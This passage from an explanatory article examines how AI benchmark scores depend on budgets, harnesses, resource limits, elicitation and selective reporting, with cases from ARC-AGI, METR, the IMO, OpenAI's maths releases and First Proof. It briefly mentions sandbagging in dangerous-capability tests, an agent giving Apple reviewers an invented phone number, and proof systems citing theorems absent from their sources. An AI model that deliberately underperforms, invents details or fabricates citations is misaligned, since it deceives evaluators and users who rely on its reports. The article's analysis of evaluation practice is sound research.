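|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan hy4 | 15 | 4.4 million | $3.71 | $19 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 16.2 million | $32.09 | $145 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 | 33.5 million | $67.60 | $163 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 37 | 39.4 million | $397.16 | $827 |

GPT-6 Astra solved the most tasks, five more than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it cost about $25,000 more, or $5,000 per extra task. Each model ran each task only once, so the lead could be luck. Hy4 has by far the lowest cost per solved task. Its developer, Tencent, employs several members of the team that built the benchmark.

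The models would have cost different amounts even with equal token use. DeepSeek V4 Flash used 45.5 million tokens per task, more than Astra, and cost $10.07. The dollar figures are based on list prices and omit the discount that companies often give for repeatedly sent text. Because an agent resends its history at every step, the estimates probably overstate costs most for long runs.

Across all the models, the third hour accounted for 51% of the spending but only 21% of the solutions. Astra found nearly all of its solutions in the first hour, so a shorter time limit would have made it look far cheaper per success and barely lowered its score.

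Checking was also free. Whenever an agent reported that it had finished, the harness ran the grader and sent the agent back to work if it was wrong. Astra reported finishing an average of 24 times per unsolved task, and MiniMax M3 did so 58 times. Paying a person $3 to check each of MiniMax M3's reports would add $174 to an unsolved task, while the model itself cost about $21 per task.

On other benchmarks, too, solving slightly more tasks can cost much more. In *HealthAgentBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 38 of 75 healthcare tasks for $136, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 43 for $354. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) found that cost per task varied about a hundredfold among 24 models on office work.

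The cost ranking also depends on what the buyer counts as a success. On ThinkingBox-Bench, Li and colleagues ranked 18 models by cost per successful attempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol came first (about 13 cents) and GPT-6 Astra eighth. When they instead divided the total cost by the number of tasks a model solved in all 20 attempts, Astra rose to second and Sol fell to third.

### o3 and the $4,560 puzzle

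The cost of achieving a benchmark score became a public issue in December 2024 with OpenAI's o3. ARC-AGI-1, an earlier benchmark from the makers of ARC-AGI-3, asks the solver to infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview version of o3, tested on 100 non-public puzzles, scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle, at $26 per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples per puzzle, at $4,560 per puzzle.

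With the larger budget, o3 therefore solved about 12 more puzzles for an extra $453,000, or roughly $38,000 each. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. Both scores were far above GPT-4o's 5%, and ARC Prize argued that no amount of spending on GPT-4 would have produced them. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on most of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training.

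Since the test, ARC Prize has twice recalculated the dollar costs of these same runs as OpenAI published prices for related models. The two costs above assume $80 per million tokens. In the same table, the cost for o3 with 6 samples on 400 public puzzles works out at about $600 per million, so that row seems to have kept an older price. At $600 per million, the cheaper result above would have cost about $200 per puzzle. A cost in dollars is hard to interpret later unless the evaluator also gives the number of tokens and the price per token.

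High scores on these puzzles soon became cheap. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for $11.65 per puzzle, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. That beat o3's best score at about one 390th of the cost. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 98.5%. The 2024 result showed early what a model could do, but at a price too high for ordinary work.

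### Limits that look neutral

Whether an evaluator limits agents by steps or by time can decide which agent does better. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, hy4 took 141 seconds per step and needed a median of 58 steps to solve a task, while MiniMax M3 took 23 seconds per step and needed a median of 218. A limit of 100 steps would be well above hy4's median but would stop MiniMax M3 before it reached most of its solutions. A limit of one hour would allow MiniMax M3 about 157 steps and hy4 about 26.

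Li and colleagues calculate that hy4, which ranked fourth after three hours, would have ranked ninth after one. Results under a time limit depend partly on how quickly a company's servers respond, which can change from day to day without any change in the model. Slow responses matter to a customer who needs an answer within the hour, but they don't show which problems the model can solve.

Timeouts can also create a false plateau. If a curve flattens at 5 million tokens, extra tokens may no longer help the model, or the timeout may have ended most runs at about that point. McFadyen and colleagues set a 90-minute timeout on each call to the model and repeated every run that hit it, so that slow calls would not count as failures.

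Memory and processor limits are easier to overlook. Each agent works in a container, a sandbox with a set share of a computer's memory and processing power. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the public leaderboard. Anthropic's system shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, while the leaderboard's system allowed short spikes.

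Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement, a larger gap than the one between many adjacent models on a leaderboard.

Allowing three times the recommended resources cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but success rates changed no more than chance would explain. Most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Allowing still more resources cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised success rates by almost 4 points. Because success rose by more than errors fell, some of the gain must have come from runs that hadn't been crashing, where agents could now use approaches that needed more memory.

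In one task, for example, the agent has to fit a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large set of Python libraries. This works with generous memory, but under a tight limit it crashes the container before the agent has written any code. Others implement the mathematics using only Python's standard library. A tight limit favors the second approach, though both are reasonable.

On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, probably because those tasks need less memory. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit at which the container shuts down. It also recommends that readers doubt any lead under 3 points unless the setups match. Anthropic sells one of the models ranked this way, so it had some reason to find small gaps unconvincing, but its experiment varied only the resources.

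### Giving people the same budget

Comparisons with people also need to state the budget. RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark from METR, compared agents with human experts on AI research tasks. The agents did better with small time budgets and the people did better with large ones. If a report gave results for only one time budget, the choice of budget could have determined whether it said that AI had overtaken the experts.

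The philosopher Toby Ord describes a similar pattern in a later METR chart of cost against task length. The agents' curves flatten as spending rises, while the human line keeps climbing because an engineer costs about eight times as much for eight hours as for one. The human line is nearly straight partly because METR defines a task's length by how long it takes a person.

An **equal time** budget gives the agent and the person the same number of hours. It is the right comparison for someone with a deadline, but it rarely equalizes effort, because the agent may generate text much faster than a person can write, or consist of many copies working in parallel.

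A comparison at **equal money** gives the agent and the human expert the same budget in dollars. At $150 an hour, the $10 that AISI spent on an average hacking run would buy four minutes of an expert's time, and the longest task in that set takes an expert 12 hours. This comparison is useful to an employer choosing between an agent and a person. But its result changes with token prices and the chosen person's wage, even if neither the agent nor the person improves.

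METR (2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon", the amount of money at which a person and an agent would make equal progress on the same problem. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as little time as possible. It estimated from interviews with two regular contributors that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. In six agent runs, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, according to METR's recheck of their results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did improve the program, and the horizons across the runs ranged from $0 to $3,000.

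At the top of that range, an agent was a better buy than a person for improvements of up to about 1.2%, but not for larger ones. Running the same agent again might not double the gain, because it may only be able to find certain kinds of improvement and soon run out of them.

The comparison may be a little unfair to the agents, because experiments on rented hardware made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, while the $2,500 appears to cover only the contributors' labour. METR thinks cheaper experiments wouldn't change the horizons dramatically. Stronger models have appeared since, so the horizons are probably out of date. If an agent beats people at every level of spending, the curves will no longer cross and the measure will have no finite value. METR suggests dividing the human cost of a given result by the agent's cost instead.

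**Equal tools** assumes that the same tool helps both sides equally. A code interpreter is of little use to a person who can't program, and a person may need days to read documentation that an agent can read in minutes. Taking tools away isn't neutral either, as the dispute over memory in ARC-AGI-3 showed. The evaluator also still has to choose how much time or money each side gets. METR recommends telling both sides their budget and how they will be scored, so that they can plan.

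## Which conditions answer which question

People bring four different questions to benchmark scores, and each needs its own setup.

| Question | Setup | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is better? | The same minimal harness, tools and budget for every model | The average attempt |
| What is the most this model could do? | The best prompts, tools and harness the evaluator can find, and a large budget | Any successful attempt, if someone could recognise it |
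| Can people rely on it? | The setup they plan to use | Every attempt (pass^k) |
| What will a user get? | The product as sold, with its own tools, limits and safeguards | The answer the product returns |

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model can break into a practice server. Without tools, the model can only describe an attack, so it never gets in. With a command line, it gets in on 5% of attempts. In the developer's commercial product, a filter blocks all such requests, so an ordinary customer never gets in either.

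A security firm that wants to automate its own testing needs an agent that works every time. The chance of three successes in a row is 1 in 8,000, so the firm is right to reject this one. But a criminal who gets round the filter only has to succeed once, and can tell immediately when an attempt has worked. If attempts are independent and cost $10 each, 100 of them cost $1,000 and have a 99.4% chance of including a success. An official who took the firm's verdict as reassurance would be drawing the wrong conclusion from a correct result. (A real server might lock the attacker out after a few failures, but attackers can sometimes practise on a copy.)

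### The most a model could do

A success shows that a model can do a task in that setup, but a model that fails might have succeeded with another prompt, tool or budget. Testing for a model's limit therefore gives only a lower bound, and the true limit may be much higher.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed ways to improve a model after training, including tools, better prompts, harnesses and choosing among several answers. It compared them by converting each gain into the extra training computation that would have raised the score by the same amount. For example, if a harness lifts a model from 40% to 50%, and reaching 50% without it would take five times the training computation, the harness is equivalent to a fivefold increase in training computation.

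Most of the techniques were worth more than that, and some were worth more than 20. These are estimates, since the team ran no experiments. The team also found that fine-tuning, a short round of further training, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Many people other than the developer could therefore afford to improve a model after its release.

According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found in 2024 that on certain agent tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions.

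*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with the paper's own simple harness. With the best public harness known to use the same model, it fixed 62.2%. The simple harness already gave the model tools (a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor), with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens.

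The best harnesses typically gave the model more tools or computation. They often also included knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing tests and retrying. Some of the 29-point gap may therefore reflect preparation for this test, which would help less on an unfamiliar task.

The team also forecast scores for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, it expected 54% with weak elicitation and 87% with strong elicitation. On the hacking puzzles in Cybench, it expected 55% with weak elicitation and 66% with strong. It suspected the Cybench gap was narrower because people had put far less effort into harnesses for it. If so, a small gap between weak and strong elicitation may only mean that little effort has gone into elicitation on that benchmark.

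METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimates time horizons like AISI's, but at a 50% success rate instead of 80%. Starace notes that METR calls the published figures reasonable lower bounds, because better elicitation can make a very large difference. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models it tested and less on the rest.

Lower bounds are hard to compare. If model A's horizon is at least 50 minutes and model B's is at least 60, A may still be the better model, especially if the engineers spent longer on B. A trend is a little safer to infer from them. METR found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If better elicitation would double every model's horizon, models would have reached each length seven months earlier, but the rate of growth would be the same. If it would help newer models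 more, growth has been faster than METR measured. This is realistic, since the trend in AISI's hacking tests steepened when models had more tokens.

METR's figures are lower bounds only in the sense that better elicitation could raise them. METR found that models did worse on messier, less structured tasks, so a horizon measured on tidy tasks may overstate what the model could do in an ordinary job.

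An evaluator who only wants to know whether something is possible may need very few runs. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the single task of building a simple iPhone app and publishing it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded after one avoidable human intervention, when it lost track of where to find some login credentials. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on developing the app and almost all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

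This is good evidence that agents can publish apps, and the team warned Apple to prepare for spam. But a developer with an app to publish would want to know how often the agent succeeds, and how often it gives Apple's reviewers an invented phone number, as it did here. One run can't provide either figure. Kapoor and colleagues add that such tests can't cleanly rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. They recommend reporting a success rate per dollar, or pass@k with a large k, alongside the best result.

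### Tests for dangerous abilities

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help someone hack into computer systems or build a weapon. A cold run is the wrong setup for this, because a determined user can attach tools, retry, spend money and keep improving the harness for months after release. In the server example, the model scored 0% in the cold run but could get a criminal into the server for about $1,000.

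The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI). It covers models that could pose large-scale risks. Developers who sign it promise to use elicitation that is at least state of the art, for example by adapting computation, harnesses, tools, prompts and fine-tuning. They must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability.

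The chapter sets two minimum standards. Evaluators must elicit the model's capabilities at least as skillfully as the people who might misuse it in the scenario being tested. They must also test the model the way the developer expects customers to use it, with equivalent harnesses and tools. A developer that tested only its own product could meet the second standard and still underestimate what a skilled attacker could do with a custom harness.

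Evaluators must also have enough computation for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and enough engineering time to find bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. Where appropriate, they should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

It is hard to say how much elicitation is enough. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that people who misuse models may differ widely in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. The EU chapter sets no budget for the misuse that evaluators should imitate, but its rules on protecting models from theft describe a non-state attack as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. That much money would pay for around 100,000 runs at the $10 AISI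 spent on an average long hacking run. Evaluators can't repeat every task that often, so when a test finds nothing, they still need to leave a margin for what they might find with a larger budget.

Evaluators can also overestimate the danger. A harness written by specialists may contain knowledge that a novice attacker lacks, which would make the score too high for that attacker. The requirement to match the relevant attackers addresses this in principle, but evaluators still have to guess who those attackers are.

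Whether a score should allow for extra attempts depends partly on how quickly the user can tell if an attempt has worked. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' tests with the EU requirement, and its examples of adapted computation include flexible token limits in hacking tests and pass@5 scores in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Pass@k is a fair measure of what a hacker could achieve, because the hacker learns at once whether an attack has worked. Someone following a faulty laboratory procedure might not discover the fault for weeks, so a pass@5 score could overstate what that person would achieve with five answers from the model.

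Developers don't have to sign the code. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission was to begin enforcing them a year later.

### Does a tool reveal an ability or supply one?

When a model fails without a tool and succeeds with it, the model may already have had the ability, or the tool may have supplied it. Psychologists face a similar problem when they test infants and animals. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes what a system knows (competence) from what it does when tested (performance).

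Babies seem to know something about gravity but lack the motor control to show it. They drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but in experiments they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, apparently surprised.

The same approach can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but this might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is better evidence of a missing ability than the failure to speak.

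Sign language gave Nim another way to produce words without supplying any grammar. We can similarly check whether a model's tools supply the ability being tested. A command line without software that finds weaknesses automatically lets a model act on a server, but the model still has to work out how to get in, so the test shows whether the model can hack. A calculator in an arithmetic test supplies the ability because it does the arithmetic, just as the interpreter did the counting in the problem about subsets of the numbers 1 to 20.

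Harding and Sharadin (2024) offer a more exact account in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it tried. They don't assume that a model can literally try, so they ask what best explains its output. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" because it is adding, its answer should change when the evaluator replaces 23 with 24 and stay the same when the evaluator asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model that answers 57 because the user told it to give that answer to every question is also correct, but it fails this test because its answer doesn't change with the numbers.

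Under one definition, a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds across many questions in at least one setup, counting only the outputs that qualify as attempts. How reliable it must be depends on the capability. For some harmful abilities, a single success may be concerning.

Checking whether a model's answer changes with the numbers but not with the wording can expose leaked answers, but it can't distinguish a model that adds from one that uses a calculator. An agent that copied 209728 from an answer key would have nothing to copy if the evaluator asked about divisibility by 7 instead of 5. A model that sends every sum to a calculator would still pass the test for adding, because its answers change when the numbers do and stay the same when only the wording changes.

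Settling such cases requires deciding what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin define the model as the function that takes in tokens and scores every possible next token. They treat prompts, temperature and surrounding software as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where an expert inspects a vase. But they consider this choice largely a matter of convention, and suggest that anything evaluators hold fixed in every test can count as part of the model. On this view, adding a sufficiently complex harness creates a new model, and part of the disagreement about whether a tool reveals or supplies an ability is about what to count as the model.

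Harding and Sharadin's account is more useful for refusals. They argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly changes how often it attempts them, and has little effect on whether its attempts succeed. Similarly, a model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability, even though the filtered product lacks it. A test of the shipped product therefore can't establish that the model inside is harmless.

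### The case against cold runs

Developers now train models to search, run code and build on their earlier reasoning. The strongest objection to a cold run is that it takes away the tools and earlier reasoning the model was trained to use, and so tests a setup that hardly anyone uses. OpenAI trained Deep Research, its research agent, to use tools. Without them, it might do worse than o3, the model it came from, and the result would be a poor guide to either model. OpenAI made a similar argument about retained reasoning in its dispute with ARC Prize.

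The objection also applies to comparisons, because identical conditions are not always fair. Firestone points out that psychologists who study how different species learn from rewards give rats water and adult humans money. Giving both dollars would be identical treatment, but it would not test how rats learn.

In one case from image recognition, testing people and machines on identical materials misled researchers. People could recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrank below a critical size, when their accuracy collapsed. Machines' accuracy fell gradually, which looked like a fundamental difference, but the researchers had chosen the patches by testing people. When another team chose patches by testing machines, the machines' accuracy collapsed in the same way.

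Harding and Sharadin draw the same conclusion for language models. A prompt that suits one model may limit another's performance, so they would compare models with each under the conditions in which it does best. This conflicts with using one minimal setup to decide which model is better.

Their proposal is hard to apply because someone has to find those conditions, and the search could go on indefinitely. A company with fifty engineers will probably find a better harness for its model than a company with five, and its model will then look better even if the two are equal. METR's uneven tuning shows that this can happen within a single study. An evaluator could instead give every model the same amount of engineering time and the same budget for trying out setups. The harnesses could still differ, but the results would compare what each model can do after, say, a week of engineering work.

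Attributing a gain to one component also requires a fixed setup. Claude Fable 5.1's score on Chartography doubled with tools, and readers can credit the tools with that gain only because the model was also run without them. Engineers test car engines on a bench for a similar reason. A bench test doesn't reproduce normal driving, but it separates the engine's contribution from that of the gearbox and tyres.

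The objection is right that cold runs are a poor guide to a model's limits and to its performance in use. A failed cold run is very weak evidence that the same model will fail inside a product with search and a code interpreter, and a lead in cold runs may shrink or disappear once both models have tools. The defenders are right that a comparison needs fixed conditions, but those conditions can include tools. An evaluator can give every model the same interpreter, search engine and budget, which is closer to how people use the models. Even this isn't neutral, because one developer may have trained its model on tools similar to the evaluator's while another did not.

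The cold run is still the right test for claims about what a model can do by itself, such as whether a new version reasons better about mathematics than the last one. It is also the realistic test for someone who will run the model on an offline device with no other software.

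## Contest medals and open problems: results without a fixed test

On a benchmark, the evaluator chooses the tasks before the run, and every failure lowers the score. A company that announces a contest medal or a solved open problem doesn't have to say how many attempts the model made, which other problems it failed to solve, or what help it had.

An announcement that a model has solved an open problem can involve two kinds of selection. The company may make many attempts at one problem and publish the one that worked, or it may try many problems and publish the ones the model solved. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of success on each attempt, whatever the problem. A company that runs it 100 times on one problem has an 87% chance of at least one success to announce, and so does a company that runs it once on each of 100 problems.

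These two successes are not equally informative for a mathematician with a new problem. A single success among 100 different problems could also come from a model that always solves 2% of problems and never solves the rest, and retrying the new problem wouldn't help that model.

The number of problems tried also changes the price of a result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports results that an internal version of its Astra model obtained in the summer of 2026. OpenAI estimates that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000, or $200 per result. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, passed on an unconfirmed rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions. If it is true, and each failure used as many tokens as a success, the whole effort cost about $100,000, or $10,000 per result. The ten theorems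 would be worth just as much, but someone who spent $200 on a similar problem would have only about a 2% chance of solving it.

### Three Olympiad entries

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), everyone gets the same six problems, so a company can't choose ones that are easy for its model. It can still make many attempts at each and, as in Tao's comparison, choose not to report a poor result. The best-known entries also ran under different conditions.

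| | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 42 | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Questions | translated by hand into a formal language | in ordinary language | in ordinary language |
| Time | up to three days for some problems | the students' limit | the students' limit |
| Aids the company described | proof-checking software | past solutions, general hints, more thinking time | no tools or internet access |

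At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some problems, far longer than students get. A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported 35 points with models that read the questions and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the time limit. The seven-point gain understates the progress because the later models also worked without hand translation or extra time.

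Some companies still used formal languages in 2025. Scientific American reports that the start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs for five of the six problems and that ByteDance solved four. Someone had to write the questions in a suitable form for these systems, and the systems still took days.

The two 35-point entries are harder to compare with each other. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* lists what Google DeepMind said it added for the contest: more thinking time, a set of good solutions to earlier problems and general tips on IMO questions. Mowshowitz considered this far less preparation than human contestants get. Google DeepMind's model also explored several ideas in parallel. Neither company published how many lines of reasoning it ran at once or how it chose the proof to submit.

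The IMO's president said the organisation couldn't validate the computing and human help involved, or whether the results were reproducible. Reproducibility matters because each medal rests on six problems. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of a perfect answer on each of five problems and can't do the sixth at all. It will get all five right, and reach the 35 points needed for gold, only 33% of the time. A model that won gold once could therefore miss it on two out of three repeats.

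Some evidence suggests that a harness alone can decide whether a model reaches gold. Scientific American reported that when the testing site MathArena gave the 2025 problems to five public models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, none produced a completely correct solution. But *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Huang and Yang in which those two models reached gold-medal level on the same exam, using a harness that makes the model write solutions and then check them. However, Huang and Yang built the harness by hand and could do so after the problems were public.

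The amount of computation behind a medal-level result can also vary widely. Feng and colleagues, who work at or with Google DeepMind, report that by January 2026 a newer version of the company's model needed about a hundredth of the computation to match its gold-medal predecessor on 30 Olympiad-level problems. With a very large amount of computation, it also solved the sixth problem of the 2025 exam, which the earlier model had failed. The team ran the model once per problem at each level of computation to rule out picking the best run, but cautioned that the exam had been public for six months.

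OpenAI's model gave no answer to that sixth problem, and its developers described this to Scientific American as progress against AI models' tendency to make things up. A missing answer and a wrong proof both score zero at the IMO, but a wrong proof also leaves a mathematician with the work of finding the mistake. Declining to answer is also a kind of selection, this time by the model. Feng and colleagues' research agent, Aletheia, returned solutions to fewer than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises, and over 82% of those solutions were correct. Reporting only the 82% would hide the fact that Aletheia solved about half the set.

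### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of results, each solving or making progress on an open problem. Nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. Results took an average of about three hours of the computation behind ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive subscription.

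Publishing the number of problems posed makes it possible to work out a rate:

372 / 4,000 = 9.3%

The total of 372 problems counts partial progress as a success. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI describes 63% of them as fully solved and says it solved special cases of another 27%. Counting only the full solutions gives about 234 problems, or 5.9% of those posed. A complete proof in the Lean proof checker accompanies 42% of the results, about 156, or 3.9% of the problems posed. Some of those 156 may be partial results. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

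The meaning of any of these rates depends on how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. The new list may be harder, so the drop to 9% doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse or that the first figure was wrong. The 9% figure estimates the model's chance of solving a mathematician's next problem only if that problem resembles the ones on the list. A list of the roughly 3,600 problems without a result would show whether the successes cluster in a few fields.

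The number of attempts is uncertain too. A single prompt is strong evidence that nobody steered the model during the run, but it doesn't show that there was only one attempt, because someone can send the same prompt several times and keep the best reply. The results may also come from more than one version of the model. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says training began on 28 August and the model had already resolved more than 100 open problems by 21 September.

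Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of the computation at $100 to $1,000 per result. If each failure cost as much as each success, OpenAI spent about 11 times that for each family of results, or $1,100 to $11,000. The published average of three hours covers only the results, so it doesn't show how long the model worked on the problems it failed to solve.

Only ten of the proofs came with their prompts. For the others, readers can't tell whether the model was asked if a conjecture was true or was asked to prove it false, which would have given away part of the answer. They also can't tell whether the prompt suggested a method.

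A week before the release, an advisory group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study had asked for this kind of information. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models altogether. It also asked them to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result, Constantin reports. OpenAI partly met the second request by publishing its average computing time and ten prompts. But the model is private, so nobody outside the company can rerun it on the same problems.

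If Lean accepts a proof and the formal statement matches the original problem, the theorem is proved, whether the model needed one attempt or ten thousand and whether or not a person helped. But conditions like these matter for claims about what the model can do.

In one October result, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros control how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The written proof is 199 pages, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the function's definition from Lean's standard mathematical library. A mathematician can therefore check what the theorem claims in minutes and let the computer check the proof. For the release as a whole, Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

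Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes individual AI results in mathematics as an "existence proof" that AI can make significant contributions. To learn more, Epoch AI compiled a fixed list of open problems and sorted them by significance with mathematicians' help. A fixed list lets readers see which problems a model failed to solve and compare models on the same problems, although a company could still make any number of attempts at each.

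### First Proof: the same problems with and without controls

The organisers of the First Proof project let entrants set their own conditions in one round of research problems and set the conditions themselves in another. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published *First Proof* in February 2026, with ten questions from their own research. They knew the answers but had not shared them. Anyone could work on the problems for a week with any system, and the organisers did not grade the answers or check how much of the work the AI had done.

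OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes an entry that combined the work of several versions of an internal model still in training. One version solved problems 9 and 10 over the first weekend, and later versions solved problem 6 and, two days after that, problem 4. OpenAI staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising. After experts commented, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting. For some problems, they submitted the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgement.

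OpenAI at first believed that six of its ten proofs were probably right, then accepted that the one for problem 2 was wrong. The remaining five are evidence of what the model could do with expert supervision. They don't show how many problems it would have solved alone, and OpenAI acknowledged that the process was not a properly controlled evaluation.

For the second round, the organisers ran everything themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, set these conditions:

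- Each system had to consist of code that calls models available to the public on 28 May 2026, and the organisers would publish the code and logs.
- The system received ten problems in one file and had 24 hours to return ten solutions, with no human interaction and no limit on tokens.
- It ran on the organisers' rented computers, with enough internet access to call the models and download papers.
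- Two or three expert referees judged each solution without knowing which system had written it.

A solution passed if the referees judged it essentially flawless or needing only minor revisions. When referees couldn't decide whether a gap was minor, the organisers asked them whether they would trust a fix by a mathematician in the field without checking it.

Nature reports that the best single system scored six, one fewer than the combined total of seven. Three of the four systems relied mainly on the same model, GPT-5.5 Pro, so the round also gives some evidence about harnesses.

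| System | Main model | Cost | Result on problem 3 | Cost of problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt per problem (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | $117 | rejected | $16 |
| ProofCouncil (Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | $3,186 | passed | $712 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | $4,799 | rejected | $637 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1,014 | rejected | $80 |

On problem 3, a question in probability, ProofCouncil found a partial answer that the referees judged correct and new. The other two GPT-5.5 Pro systems based their proofs on claims that didn't appear in the sources they cited. Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that a harness can improve on its base model, but at a substantial cost. The UCLA result shows that spending more doesn't guarantee an improvement. Technical faults left ProofCouncil without an answer to problem 6 and disrupted some of Momus's runs, so both systems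 may be better than their results suggest.

Problem 2 shows how internet access and earlier work can help. Its author, Richard Schwartz, had recently solved a famous question about the shortest possible paper Möbius band, and he rephrased it so that nobody could just quote the published theorem. All three GPT-5.5 Pro systems passed by adapting the published argument to the new setting, mostly without proper credit. Schwartz had expected that a good graduate student who knew the argument would solve the problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might work on it for years. The passes are therefore better evidence that the systems can adapt a known proof than that they can discover one.

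The problems in the controlled round were still selected. Before choosing the ten, the organisers had the authors try their candidates on several public models for up to 30 minutes. They dropped two problems after the models found closely related results in the literature, and the models solved none of the ten that remained. This screening made the test harder, but each problem already had a human proof of at most eight pages, which makes it easier than a typical open problem. The best system's six out of ten therefore can't be compared with OpenAI's 9%, since the October problems had no known solution and some may not have a short one.

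Human referees also had to do the work of a proof checker. On problem 4, the OpenAI system cited a theorem that it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, and deduced the answer from it in a few steps. Guth's paper doesn't contain the theorem, which was essentially the statement the system had to prove. All three referees noticed, but a reader who trusted the citation would have accepted the proof.

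### Grading the AI's part in a result

Since most results don't come from a controlled test, some researchers have proposed labels that record how much of the work an AI did. Feng and colleagues grade a result on two separate scales. The autonomy scale has three grades: primarily human, human–AI collaboration, and essentially autonomous. The mathematical significance scale runs from Level 0 to Level 4: negligible novelty, minor novelty, publishable research, major advance, and landmark breakthrough.

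The two scales are separate because a model can work alone on something trivial or play a small part in something important. The team graded its own results on both scales. It placed a paper on eigenweights, which are certain constants in geometry, at Level 2 and rated it essentially autonomous because the AI produced all the mathematics without human intervention. It rated another Level 2 paper, on inequalities for systems of interacting particles, as a collaboration. None of the team's results reached Level 3.

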